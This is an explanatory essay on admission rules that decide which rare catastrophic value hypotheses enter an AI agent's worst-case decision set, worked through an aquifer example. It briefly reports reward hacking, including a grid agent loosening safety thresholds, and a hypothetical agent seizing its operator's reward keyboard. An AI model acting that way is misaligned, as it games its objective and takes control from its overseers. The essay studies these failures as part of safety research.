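# Severity-weighted admission rules: keeping rare catastrophic hypotheses in worst-case decisions

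## Choosing for the worst case among uncertain values

Severity-weighted admission rules belong to the theory of decisions under uncertainty about values. They apply to an agent, human or artificial, that does not know which of several accounts of what matters is correct. The agent guards against error by considering how badly each action could turn out across those accounts. It needs a list of accounts to consider, since an action's worst case depends on which accounts are listed. A simple policy is to list only the probable ones. A severity-weighted rule lowers the probability threshold for an account if, on that account, one of the available actions does grave or irreversible harm. This is meant to protect against rare disasters, but anyone can describe a disaster, and a low enough threshold will admit imaginary ones, which can stop the agent from acting or push it towards the wrong action.

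### Why an agent may be unsure what to value

Designers of artificial agents often specify goals with a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes her reward function with grass and dirt paths in mind. When the robot meets lava, which the function doesn't score sensibly, the highest-scoring route may run through it. The paper proposes that the robot treat the written function as evidence of what Alice wants. She tested it on ground without lava, where a function that penalizes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour, so the test gives the robot no reason to think she meant lava to be ignored.

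A value hypothesis is a candidate account of what the agent ought to value, and it assigns a worth to the outcome of each action. The agent starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and revises it by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true, then rescaling so that the results sum to one. The result is the hypothesis's posterior probability. Evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well leaves their relative odds unchanged. This matters a great deal for rare catastrophes, because the agent cannot learn whether lava is bad by driving over grass and dirt, however often it does so.

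An agent cannot infer what people want from their behaviour alone, because it also has to assume something about how they plan. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) contains a short proof that, for any observed behaviour and any reward function, some planning procedure would turn that reward function into that behaviour. Someone who pumps a well dry may want it dry, or may want water for decades and plan badly. Designers can also be uncertain about their own preferences. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish ignorance of facts from what they call specification uncertainty, where a designer could in principle write out her preferences but does not know, before doing that work, which specification would capture them.

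An agent that ignores its uncertainty and optimises its best guess can do serious harm if that guess leaves out things that matter, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) show in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their example, the designers of a recommender system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but put only revenue and engagement into the objective. Attention is limited, so the four compete. Overall utility rises for a while, then falls as the system sacrifices diversity and well-being for more revenue and engagement. They prove that, under certain conditions on the trade-offs and if the omitted attributes can fall far enough, pushing any fixed incomplete objective to its limit takes utility below any chosen level.

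Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, attribute the danger to competence. They describe a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. Random behaviour would have been harmless by comparison. Their central theorem assumes that the worth of one outcome carries no information about the worth of another, a strong assumption that they relax only in part. They also prove that, under a mild condition, an agent that optimises less hard can do better than no agent at all. Tests on current systems show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that directly optimising the observed reward reliably raised it, while hidden safety performance failed to improve and sometimes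 got worse. *SpecBench* (2026) found that the gap between coding agents' measured and real performance widened as the agents took more steps.

### Averaging, and planning for the worst

An agent that keeps several hypotheses in play still has to act on them somehow. The usual method is to maximise expected value. The agent multiplies the worth of an action under each hypothesis by the posterior probability of that hypothesis, adds up the products, and picks the action with the highest total:

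EV(a) = Σ P(H) × V_H(a)

Here a is an action, P(H) is the posterior probability of hypothesis H, and V_H(a) is the value of a under H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) presents expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and describes challenges to it, including imprecise probabilities, unbounded values and aversion to risk.

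Maximin, a rule that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, works differently. The agent fixes a worst-case set S of hypotheses, finds the lowest worth of each action over S, and picks the action whose lowest worth is highest:

choose the a that maximises min V_H(a), with H ranging over S

The second formula does not use probability. Probability can help decide which hypotheses belong to S, but once in S, a hypothesis with a probability of 0.003 counts as much as one with a probability of 0.90. This is why the admission rule, which determines what goes into S, matters so much.

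Why would anyone give up averaging? Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that averages over reward functions plans exactly as if it were certain of their mean, which throws away the uncertainty that the inference was meant to supply. They had their robot plan against the worst of a set of reward functions drawn at random from the posterior. On simulated test maps with 5% lava, which the training maps lacked, it stepped on lava less often than a robot that took the written score literally, though the advantage was less secure when the robot saw the terrain only through a classifier that had never met lava. (A random draw is itself an admission rule, and a leaky one: a hypothesis with probability 0.003 has about a 26% chance of turning up in a hundred draws.)

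A second motive is distrust of the probabilities themselves. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) separates uncertainty that an agent can sensibly average over from Knightian uncertainty, where it has no grounds for assigning probabilities. Under Knightian uncertainty, the paper's agent judges each policy by the least favourable admissible hypothesis. In a proof of concept limited to very small decision problems, it achieved lower worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best available result) than classical learners.

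The two motives are slightly at odds with admission rules. An agent that uses posterior probabilities to build the worst-case set and then ignores them is trusting them for one purpose but not for another. This is defensible if the agent can tell a serious possibility from a remote one but cannot tell a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.001. It is harder to defend if the cutoff falls between two such numbers.

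### The aquifer

Suppose an AI system manages an aquifer that supplies a farming district. This season it can pump fast, pump slowly or wait. It has three value hypotheses that it takes seriously and two that somebody made up.

| Value hypothesis | Posterior probability | Pump fast | Pump slowly | Wait |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| H1: this season's water supply is what matters | 0.90 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
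| H2: supply matters somewhat less | 0.097 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| H3: lasting damage to the aquifer matters greatly | 0.003 | −1000 | 6 | 0 |
| H4: invented; slow pumping is a catastrophe | one in a billion | 8 | −10¹² | 0 |
| H5: invented; waiting is a catastrophe | one in a billion | 8 | 8 | −10¹² |

The first three probabilities sum to one because the two billionths are rounded away. Zero is the value of things as they are today.

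We leave H4 and H5 aside for now. If the system admits only hypotheses with a probability of at least 0.01, it admits H1 and H2 but not H3. Across H1 and H2, the lowest worth is 7 for fast pumping, 6 for slow pumping and 0 for waiting, so maximin picks fast pumping.

Now let the system average over all three hypotheses:

- Pump fast: 0.90 × 10 + 0.097 × 7 + 0.003 × (−1000) = 9 + 0.679 − 3 = 6.68
- Pump slowly: 0.90 × 8 + 0.097 × 6 + 0.003 × 6 = 7.2 + 0.582 + 0.018 = 7.80
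- Wait: 0

Expected value favours slow pumping, while maximin favours fast pumping, which might ruin the aquifer. Maximin is usually thought to be the more cautious rule. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), for instance, describes maximin policies as generally conservative because they optimise against the worst possible rewards. That holds when the worst rewards are in the set. Averaging gives H3 a small weight, which is still enough to lower the expected value of fast pumping by three points. The cutoff excludes H3 entirely, and would do so even if the −1000 were −1,000,000.

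Admitting H3 reverses the maximin choice. The lowest worth of fast pumping drops to −1000, while that of slow pumping stays at 6 and that of waiting stays at 0. The system therefore pumps slowly rather than waiting, since slow pumping has positive worth on every hypothesis in the set.

More evidence might not fix the problem with the cutoff either. H2 and H3 assign the same values to slow pumping and to waiting. If the district's farmers rate only those two options, their ratings are equally likely under both hypotheses, and the odds between H2 and H3 stay at 97 to 3 however many farmers reply. The hypotheses differ only on fast pumping, and trying it to find out which is right would risk the harm that H3 predicts.

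The reversal depends on where each hypothesis puts its zero. Adding 2000 to every entry in the H3 row gives 1000, 2006 and 2000. Someone who believes H3 would still rank the three actions in the same order, by the same margins. The expected-value choice also stays the same, because every action gains the same 6 points. But maximin goes back to fast pumping, since H3 no longer contains the lowest number in any column. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this sensitivity with their robot and concluded that worst-case planning needs a reference point. One option they tried was to fix the initial state at zero under every reward function, as the table does. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues use a similar reference point, the value that results if nobody deploys the agent. Anything below that is detrimental, including a robot knocking over a vase, so they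 need a further measure to decide when a loss is a catastrophe. In the aquifer example, it is stipulated that −1000 is grave. A real system would have to compute a severity score, a number for how bad or irreversible the harm is, across hypotheses that disagree about value.

### Two ways to get the set wrong

An admission rule can leave out a true catastrophe or let in a false one. In the aquifer example, if H3 is true and the system has left it out, the system pumps fast and gets −1000 where it could have had 6, a loss of 1006. If H3 is false and the system has let it in, the system pumps slowly and loses 2 points under H1 or 1 point under H2. Weighted by the posterior, the loss is about 3.02 from omitting H3 and about 1.90 from admitting it, and the difference is the gap of 1.12 between the two expected values above. Admitting H3 is therefore better here, but fairly narrowly, and the advantage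 depends on slow pumping being nearly as good as fast pumping on the probable hypotheses. Other false alarms can cause larger losses. If the system also admits H4, a threat that somebody invented, slow pumping gets by far the lowest payoff so far, so the system waits and forgoes 8 points if H1 is true.

One could try to eliminate the first error by admitting every hypothesis. *Be Considerate* (2021) contains a rule under which the agent takes the worst case over every value function with non-zero probability, in order to avoid rare disasters. This rule excludes nothing the agent can represent, so it gives no protection from H4. Dropping all restrictions on what people might value makes the approach hopeless, because some reward function then counts against any policy the agent follows. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* repeats an earlier result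 that, for any policy, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst one available.

Narrowing the set brings the first error back, as Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) show experimentally in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They admit every reward function that has a given correlation with the written one, measured on the situations that a trusted reference policy visits. The correlation doesn't constrain rewards in situations that policy never visits, so the worst admissible reward can be arbitrarily bad there. Liu and colleagues note that too broad a set may make the agent overly cautious, so they also try a narrower one that contains only weighted sums of known features. Agents trained on the narrow set did best against worst cases built from those features. When the test included features that the designers had left out, the performance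 of these agents declined, while that of agents trained on the broad set barely declined.

A worst-case rule produces some false alarms even when uncertainty is measured correctly. The lava-avoiding robot of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would also stay away from an unfamiliar pot of gold, because the rule treats every unknown as a possible lava field.

### The families of rules

The simplest family of rules, probability cutoffs, admits hypotheses on probability alone. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses a variant that admits the most probable hypotheses until together they cover a set share of the posterior. A stakes-scaled threshold lowers the probability required for admission as the severity score or the stakes of the decision rise. Harm-weighted guardrails block an action when its estimated probability of harm is too high, and they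 give extra weight to the hypotheses under which the action does damage. A graded penalty keeps every hypothesis in the calculation but penalizes the less probable ones more heavily. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a smooth rule of this sort for language models that learn from human ratings. A lexical safety constraint makes the agent meet a safety requirement before it weighs any other goal. A precautionary tiebreak favours the more alarming hypothesis, or the safer action, only when other considerations are balanced. De minimis thresholds work in the opposite direction from most of these rules, by having the agent ignore any possibility below a set probability, however grave.

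## How a probability cutoff drops rare catastrophes

The cutoff of 0.01 in the aquifer example was arbitrary, and a better-motivated one might keep H3. Cohen and Hutter set theirs by total probability. Their agent is an idealised reinforcement learner, which chooses actions to collect reward and learns from the results. Its hypotheses are world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any sequence of actions. A world-model that predicts no further reward after some action corresponds to H3 in the aquifer example.

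At each step the agent ranks its world-models from most to least probable under its posterior. It adds them in that order to the worst-case set until their total probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers fix in advance. For each policy, it then finds the lowest expected reward under any model in the set, and it follows the policy with the highest minimum. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic".

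Such an agent would still pump fast. H1 covers 0.90, which is too little. H2 brings the total to 0.997, which exceeds 0.95, so the agent stops there and never reaches H3. The same happens at β = 0.99. H3 enters only if β is at least 0.997, because only then does the total after H2 fail to exceed it. (The invented H4 and H5 stay out until β is within about two billionths of 1.)

Setting β at 0.998 works with five hypotheses, but a real agent would have many more, and the ranking ignores their content. Suppose that 0.004 of H2's probability belongs to a variant that agrees with H2 except that slow pumping is a slight nuisance, worth −1, perhaps because of the noise. This variant is more probable than H3, so any β that admits H3 also admits the variant. The worst case for slow pumping is now −1 and the worst case for waiting is still 0, so the agent waits and gives up an expected value of about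 7.77 to avoid a slight nuisance. Adding a hypothesis to the set can lower an action's worst case but never raise it, so when an agent raises β to admit one grave hypothesis, every trivial hypothesis ranked above it can also lower the worst case of a good action.

### The precedent theorem and the size of β

Cohen and Hutter prove a safety result that seems to justify a high β despite its drawbacks. The result applies to any complexity class (the problems a computer can solve within given limits on time and memory) and any event whose occurrence a program can check within those limits. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never causes that event for the first time, not counting actions it hands over to a human mentor. The designers need not describe the event or even be able to recognise it.

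The proof uses the true world-model, μ, and a modified version of it, μ_E. The modified model makes the same predictions as μ until the event E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. While μ_E is in the worst-case set, any policy that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible, so the agent picks another policy or defers.

What could push the twin out? It is sure of its place while its posterior exceeds 1 − β, because the excluded models together hold less than that. Until E happens, the twin and the truth predict the same things, so the twin's posterior falls only when the truth's does. That can happen through bad luck, but a mathematical inequality due to Doob limits it: the probability that the truth's posterior ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. Putting these together, and writing w(μ_E) for the twin's prior probability, gives

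P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

Cohen and Hutter write the denominator as c_E × w(μ), where w(μ) is the truth's prior and c_E is the ratio of the twin's prior to the truth's, so the denominator equals the twin's prior.

The lower the twin's prior, the closer β must be to 1. If the prior is 0.003, then β = 0.997 gives a bound of zero, which guarantees nothing, and a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99997. If the prior is one in a billion, the same guarantee requires β = 1 − 10⁻¹¹.

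Cohen and Hutter play down one part of this because, if the mentor acts for a while before the agent takes over, experience will raise the probability of the true model, and w(μ) can start out quite large. But the same experience raises the twin's probability by the same factor, so their ratio, c_E, doesn't change. Since the two probabilities cannot add up to more than one, the twin's probability cannot exceed c_E/(1 + c_E). If the agent's prior made a catastrophe a thousand times less plausible than its absence, the designers need 1 − β below about a thousandth, however long the training.

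The theorem also assumes that the agent's model class includes the true world-model and is rich enough to contain the twin. It puts no limit on the agent's computation. Cohen and Hutter accept that the design is intractable unless the model class is very simple, and they propose that practical methods approximate it.

A very high β also keeps the agent from using much of what it knows. They reason informally that an X% pessimistic agent can be expected to act on a pattern in its environment if it is more than X% confident that the pattern is real. They think people overlook plenty of patterns that deserve 99% confidence, so a 99% pessimistic agent might still outperform its mentor. There must be far fewer patterns that deserve 99.997% confidence. They also cite experiments from 2003 in which planning for the very worst case did more harm than good.

 

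The theorem does not refer to harm. There is a twin hypothesis for every checkable event that has not yet happened, including one under which reward stops forever the first time the system pumps on a Tuesday. Hypotheses like this are contrived and have no support beyond being conceivable, but the theorem relies on admitting them along with the warnings that deserve attention.

### Coverage and value-at-risk

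The coverage of a set is the probability that it contains the truth. Cohen and Hutter reach the coverage they want by taking the most probable hypotheses first, but other sets may have the same coverage, and a designer could choose the one with the best guarantee. That choice is worse for H3 than a plain cutoff.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study agents that want a good result with high probability, such as a doctor choosing a treatment when the diagnosis is uncertain. The unknown there is a fact and not a value, but the arithmetic carries over. Their agent cares about value-at-risk, which is the largest worth that an action attains with at least the required probability q:

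VaR_q(a) = the largest v for which P(V_H(a) ≥ v) ≥ q

They prove that such an agent loses nothing by applying maximin to a set of possibilities with coverage q, if it chooses the set well.

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves which set of outcomes with coverage of at least q gives a fixed action the highest worst-case worth. The action's value-at-risk is the highest worth it reaches with probability at least q. For any set with this coverage, the action is worth at least the set's lowest value whenever the truth is in the set, so that lowest value cannot exceed the value-at-risk. The set of all outcomes on which the action is worth at least its value-at-risk reaches this limit, and by definition it has enough coverage. This set is therefore the best one, and it leaves out every outcome on which the action is worth less than its value-at-risk.

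For fast pumping, with the invented hypotheses set aside, the figures are:

| Hypothesis | Worth of fast pumping | Probability | Probability of doing at least this well |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| H2 | 7 | 0.097 | 0.997 |
| H3 | −1000 | 0.003 | 1 |

At 99% coverage, fast pumping has a value-at-risk of 7, because it is worth at least 7 with probability 0.997 but worth 10 with probability only 0.90. The best set contains H1 and H2. Slow pumping has a value-at-risk of 6 and waiting has 0, so the agent pumps fast. If the designers require more than 99.7% coverage, the value-at-risk of fast pumping drops to −1000 and the agent pumps slowly instead.

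So far this looks like the β rule, with the same critical number, but the two differ once H4 and H5 are included again. Fast pumping is worth 8 under both hypotheses, which is above 7, so both belong to the set of outcomes at or above the value-at-risk. H3 does not, though it is three million times as probable as either. Dropping H4 and H5 would not change the guarantee for fast pumping. A plain cutoff leaves H3 out because it is improbable, whereas the coverage-optimal set leaves it out because it is the worst, since a set that must leave something out gets its best guarantee that way. The coverage-optimal set therefore takes severity into account, but wrongly treats it as a reason to exclude a hypothesis.

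The guarantee is correct, since fast pumping is worth at least 7 with probability 0.997. Such a guarantee is a poor goal when the remaining 0.3% includes a ruined aquifer, but it is sensible for many decisions. Kiyani and colleagues report that, in tests on medical diagnosis and recommendation, their method gave higher utility than rival methods at each required level of safety.

The full method has to meet the required coverage only on average across many cases, and it gives up coverage where that raises the guaranteed value most. An agent with 99% coverage overall could therefore ignore a catastrophe with a 3% probability in one district if it makes up the coverage in others.

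In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) object that value-at-risk does not distinguish moderate from extreme losses beyond the threshold. They instead use conditional value-at-risk, which averages over the worst outcomes. For fast pumping, the worst 1% of outcomes consists of 0.3% at −1000 and 0.7% at 7, an average of about −295. For slow pumping the average is 6, so slow pumping is the better choice under this measure.

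In one of the paper's experiments, a radio transmitter aims a beam at a receiver whose estimated direction is off by three degrees to one side or the other. The value-at-risk agent ignores outcomes with a probability below 0.3. While both errors are more probable than that, it aims between them. Once the probability of one error reaches 0.7, it abruptly switches to aiming at that side and ignores the other. The agent that averages over the tail shifts its aim gradually. In a more realistic simulation, the value-at-risk method exceeded the target for average tail loss in 53.4% of 500 trials, while the tail-averaging method met it in all 500. The size of that gap is unsurprising, because only the tail-averaging method was built to control average tail loss, but the same abrupt switch happens to H3.

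Invented catastrophes can also distort an average over the tail. If we put H4 and H5 back, a one-in-a-billion chance of −10¹² lowers the average of the worst 1% to about −100,000 for both slow pumping and waiting. Fast pumping, at −295, is then the best of the three.

### Why more data may not help

Even if H3 is true, more evidence may never raise its probability above the cutoff, because the farmers' ratings of slow pumping and waiting leave the odds between H2 and H3 at 97 to 3, however many farmers reply.

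*The likelihood approach to statistics as a theory of imprecise probability* (Cattaneo, 2009) measures how well data discriminate between two models by the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that the models gave the data. For H2 and H3 that ratio is 1, so the ratings don't help discriminate between them. Cohen and Hutter's twin is the general case. Until the event happens, the twin's probability is always c_E times that of the true model, so the data neither confirm nor rule out a catastrophe that nobody has triggered.

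The odds between H2 and H3 are fixed, but their separate probabilities can still change. Suppose the farmers' ratings of slow pumping fit a worth of 6 better than a worth of 8, by ten to one. H2 and H3 both gain on H1. The posterior becomes about 0.474 for H1, 0.511 for H2 and 0.016 for H3, so H3 clears the cutoff of 0.01. If the ratings had favoured 8 by ten to one, H3 would have fallen to about 0.0003, below the cutoff. So whether the system accounts for lasting damage depends on how farmers rate slow pumping, even though nobody has asked them about the damage.

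Fixed odds between world-models can also help the agent. Cohen and Hutter imagine an operator in Oxford who types the agent's reward on a keyboard. In one world-model, the reward is whatever number is entered. In another, it is the operator's satisfaction. The two models agree until someone tampers with the keyboard, so their relative odds stay fixed until then. An ordinary Bayesian agent would have reason to seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set would see little value in doing so, because seizing the keyboard yields little reward under the satisfaction model. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as informal, and it requires the satisfaction model to be probable enough to enter the set, a condition that H3 fails.

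The deadlock holds only for evidence that the two hypotheses predict equally well. Without pumping fast itself, the system can ask the farmers what they would think of a permanently depleted aquifer, or study districts that have already pumped one dry. If H2 and H3 predict different results, the odds between them will change. This is probably the best reply to the constant-odds argument, but it is little use against catastrophes that nobody has thought to ask about.

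### Cutoffs relative to the best hypothesis

The cutoff can also be relative, admitting a hypothesis if its probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable hypothesis's. A relative cutoff always admits at least the most probable hypothesis, whereas a fixed cutoff of 0.01 may admit none if the agent spreads its belief over a thousand hypotheses. In the aquifer example, H3 is 1/300 as probable as H1, so it is admitted if the required fraction is 1/300 or less.

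The best-known rule of this kind compares how well the hypotheses predicted the evidence and leaves their prior probabilities out of it. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, examine it under the name Alpha Cut. Their agent holds a set of probability distributions, with no weights attached, and drops any distribution that gave the evidence less than α times the probability that the best one gave it. *In all LikelihoodS* (2023) applies the same test to sets of priors in machine learning:

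keep π if m(π) ≥ α × max m(π)

where m(π) is the probability of the evidence under π. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) uses it to decide which trained models are plausible enough to contribute to a prediction. A lower α keeps more of them.

This is an improvement for H3. H2 and H3 predicted the farmers' ratings equally well, so H3 stays as long as H2 does, however improbable it was at the start. Unfortunately, so does any invented hypothesis that makes the same predictions as H2 for everything observed so far but adds a disaster for an action nobody has tried. A prior probability of one in a billion would have kept such a hypothesis out, but Alpha Cut doesn't use priors.

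The rule can also discard a hypothesis on very little evidence. Peden and colleagues set α at 0.75 in a simulated coin-betting game and find that a single toss landing heads is enough to discard the hypothesis that the coin is fair. In their set-up this happens whenever α is above about 0.505. Lowering α does not remove the problem, because in a lottery with enough tickets one draw will still eliminate the hypothesis that the lottery is fair. Their agent did no better in the game than one that kept all its distributions. It would also pay 0.6 for a bet on heads and 0.6 for a bet on tails when only one of them could pay out 1, because it discards different distributions depending on which bet it is considering.

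In the same way, the agent could discard a catastrophe hypothesis before learning much, because the hypothesis fits the early evidence slightly worse than its rivals. Peden and colleagues mention that some writers on related views would adjust α so that the agent discards fewer hypotheses when the stakes are higher.

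## Measuring severity when the hypotheses disagree about value

To discard fewer hypotheses when the stakes are higher, an agent needs a number for the stakes. In the aquifer example, the obvious candidate is the −1000 that H3 assigns to fast pumping. Suppose the system admits a hypothesis if its probability is at least 0.01, or if its probability times its severity score is at least 1. The severity score here is the largest loss, compared with today, that any available action brings on that hypothesis. For H3 the product is 0.003 × 1000 = 3, so H3 joins H1 and H2 in the worst-case set and the system pumps slowly. (H4 and H5 have products of 1000 and would get in too, so the rule is in trouble even before anyone asks where the numbers come from.)

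### Numbers without a common unit

The 1000 has meaning only relative to the other numbers in the H3 row. Someone certain of H3 would risk ruining the aquifer for the 6 points that slow pumping brings if the chance of ruin was below about 0.6% (6 ÷ 1006). Multiplying the row by 0.01 gives −10, 0.06 and 0. This leaves the 0.6% threshold and every other trade-off unchanged, so the new row describes the same values as the old one.

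*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) makes the general point about moral theories, which correspond to value hypotheses here. The numbers that represent a theory are unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so multiplying them all by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change how the theory ranks actions and gambles. Differences in value are therefore comparable within a theory, but "−1000 under H3" and "7 under H2" have no common unit until someone adopts one.

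Adding a constant to the H3 row changed the maximin choice earlier, and rescaling the row can change which hypotheses the rule admits. Multiplying it by 0.01 lowers the product for H3 from 3 to 0.03, so the rule excludes H3 and the system pumps fast. Any factor below a third has this effect. Averaging also depends on the unit, because expected value favours fast pumping once the factor is below about 0.63.

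Something two theories agree on may not give them a common unit, even when the theories are closely related. Utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing, while prioritarianism gives more weight to gains for the worse off. Both imply that saving two people with the same lifetime wellbeing is twice as good as saving one, but if the value of saving one person is the unit, the exchange rate between the theories depends on who is saved. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord illustrate this with a drug that gives someone nine more years and a prioritarian who takes the square root of years lived. If the patient has lived 16 years, the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1 and the utilitarian gain is 9. If she has lived 64 years, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, and the utilitarian gain is still 9. One prioritarian unit is therefore worth 9 utilitarian units in the first case and more than 16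 in the second.

### Equal range and equal variance

If the theories share no common unit of value, a designer can impose one. Ted Lockhart, whose proposal the book examines, would treat the best actions as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad, so that all theories have the same range. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord would divide each incomparable theory's numbers by their standard deviation, so that all have the same variance (the average squared distance of an action's worth from the mean).

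The table below applies both conventions to the three actions, with the current state valued at zero. It includes an extra hypothesis on which only the noise from fast pumping matters, and that noise is a slight nuisance worth −1.

| Hypothesis | Largest loss as stated | With equal range | With equal variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only noise matters | 1 | 1.000 | 2.121 |
| H3: damage to the aquifer | 1000 | 0.994 | 2.115 |
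| H4: slow pumping is a catastrophe | 10¹² | 1.000 | 2.121 |
| H5: waiting is a catastrophe | 10¹² | 1.000 | 2.121 |

Both conventions neutralize the invented catastrophes, because a severity score of 1 or 2 cannot make up for a probability of one in a billion. But they also neutralize H3, and they rate the noise as severe as a ruined aquifer. When every loss has about the same severity, sorting these hypotheses by probability times severity is much the same as sorting them by probability alone, so the rule becomes a probability cutoff again. Averaging no longer protects the aquifer either, because with equal ranges the expected value is about 0.99 for fast pumping and 0.80 for slow pumping.

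The two conventions give similar results here only because there are three actions. Suppose there were a hundred, and that on some hypothesis one was disastrous and the other ninety-nine were equally good. The severity of the disaster would be 1 with equal ranges, about 10 with equal variances, and 100 under a third convention that equalises the gap between the best action and the average one. The size of the disaster cancels out of all three calculations, leaving only how unusual the bad action is.

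MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend equal variance with the idea of "equal say", which says that if there is no fact about how two theories compare, each should influence decisions only in proportion to its probability. Equal range fails this test. They imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from saving 10 billion lives down to forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. She gives the other 1% to an absolutist theory that forbids lying. Equal range makes one lie as bad as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony, so she may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her confidence in absolutism falls to 0.000001%.

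Proponents of equal variance cite two formal results. The first represents each theory as a point in space, with a coordinate for each action's worth. A theory's influence is its distance from the nearest theory on which all actions are equally good, which corresponds to the standard deviation. The second result adapts the idea of voting power. It starts from complete ignorance about how probability will be divided among theories, and measures how much a tiny increase in one theory's probability would improve the decision by that theory's own standard. Equal variance is the only convention that makes this improvement the same for all theories.

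The variance also depends on how the system counts actions. If fast pumping can use either of two identical pumps, and the system counts these as two actions, the severity of H3 falls from 2.115 to 1.994. The book avoids this by giving each action a weight, so that splitting an action splits its weight and leaves the variance unchanged.

A harder choice is whether to normalise over the actions available now or over all conceivable actions. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively prefer the former, partly because nobody can survey every conceivable action. But if someone adds an option to drain a neighbouring wetland, with a value of −100,000 under H3, then with equal ranges the severity of fast pumping under H3 falls from 0.994 to about 0.01, though fast pumping is exactly as harmful as before. Andrew Sepielli objected to Lockhart's approach that normalising within each decision makes it impossible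 to say that a decision is higher-stakes for one theory than for another. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that they are offering a procedure for deciding among incomparable theories, so there is no fact about relative stakes for it to miss. That reply works for their purpose, but it doesn't help a designer who needs a severity score to measure relative stakes.

Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that methods that avoid comparing theories, including variance normalisation, can prescribe a sequence of choices that is worse than the opposite sequence on every theory the agent takes seriously. For example, an agent might face three yes-or-no decisions under three equally probable hypotheses. In each decision, saying yes gains 1 point on two of the hypotheses and loses 100 on the third, with a different hypothesis bearing the loss each time. Normalising makes the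 loss of 100 count the same as a gain of 1, so two hypotheses outweigh one, and the agent says yes all three times and ends up 98 points down on every hypothesis.

### Using the judgements that hypotheses share

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject both equal range and equal variance as accounts of how theories really compare. They contrast a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient creatures. The natural comparison gives human lives the same value on both, so a world with 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 on the first and 500 on the second. Equal range scales down the second theory so that the 100 humans are worth only 20. They also imagine Meursault, who gradually becomes convinced that art, then other people, then his own happiness has no value. Intuitively, less and less is at stake for him. Equal range and equal variance instead scale up whatever he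 still values, keeping the total stakes the same until he values nothing.

H2 and H3 resemble the two kinds of utilitarianism. Both put slow pumping 6 points above waiting, and they differ only about fast pumping. If the system treats those 6 points as the same amount of value under both hypotheses, −1000 is a loss about 167 times as large as the gain from slow pumping. The factor of 0.01 is then no longer harmless, because it would also shrink the value of a season's water, on which the two hypotheses agree. This seems to be the best justification for the −1000 in the original table.

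Anchoring of this kind does not reduce enormous stakes. The book quotes an example from Brian Hedden, in which a policy raises the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halves average happiness. If a unit of average wellbeing counts the same as a unit of total wellbeing, an agent that averages over the two theories must adopt the policy unless it is more than 99.9999999916% confident that only average happiness matters. Someone can exploit this by inventing a catastrophic hypothesis that copies H2 for two of the actions and assigns −10¹² to the third.

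The result also depends on which shared judgement anchors the comparison. An absolutist and a utilitarian may both hold that lying is bad and saving lives is good. If we assume that saving a life is worth the same on both theories, a lie is infinitely bad on the absolutist one. If we instead assume that a lie is equally bad on both, saving a life is worth only an infinitesimal amount on the absolutist theory, and the calculation no longer contains an infinite value. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord find the first anchor more intuitive but aren't certain of it, and suggest dividing one's confidence between the two.

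They treat scale in general this way. For them, a theory with all its differences doubled is a distinct theory with its own probability. They would set that probability using intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments, as elsewhere in ethics, which is reasonable advice for a philosopher but hard to put into software. The system would have to divide the 0.003 between H3 at full size and H3 at a hundredth of the size. An equal split leaves the full-size version with 0.0015 × 1000 = 1.5, still enough for admission. Observing people's choices cannot improve the split, because someone certain of one version would make the same choices as someone certain of the other.

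### A yes-or-no definition of harm

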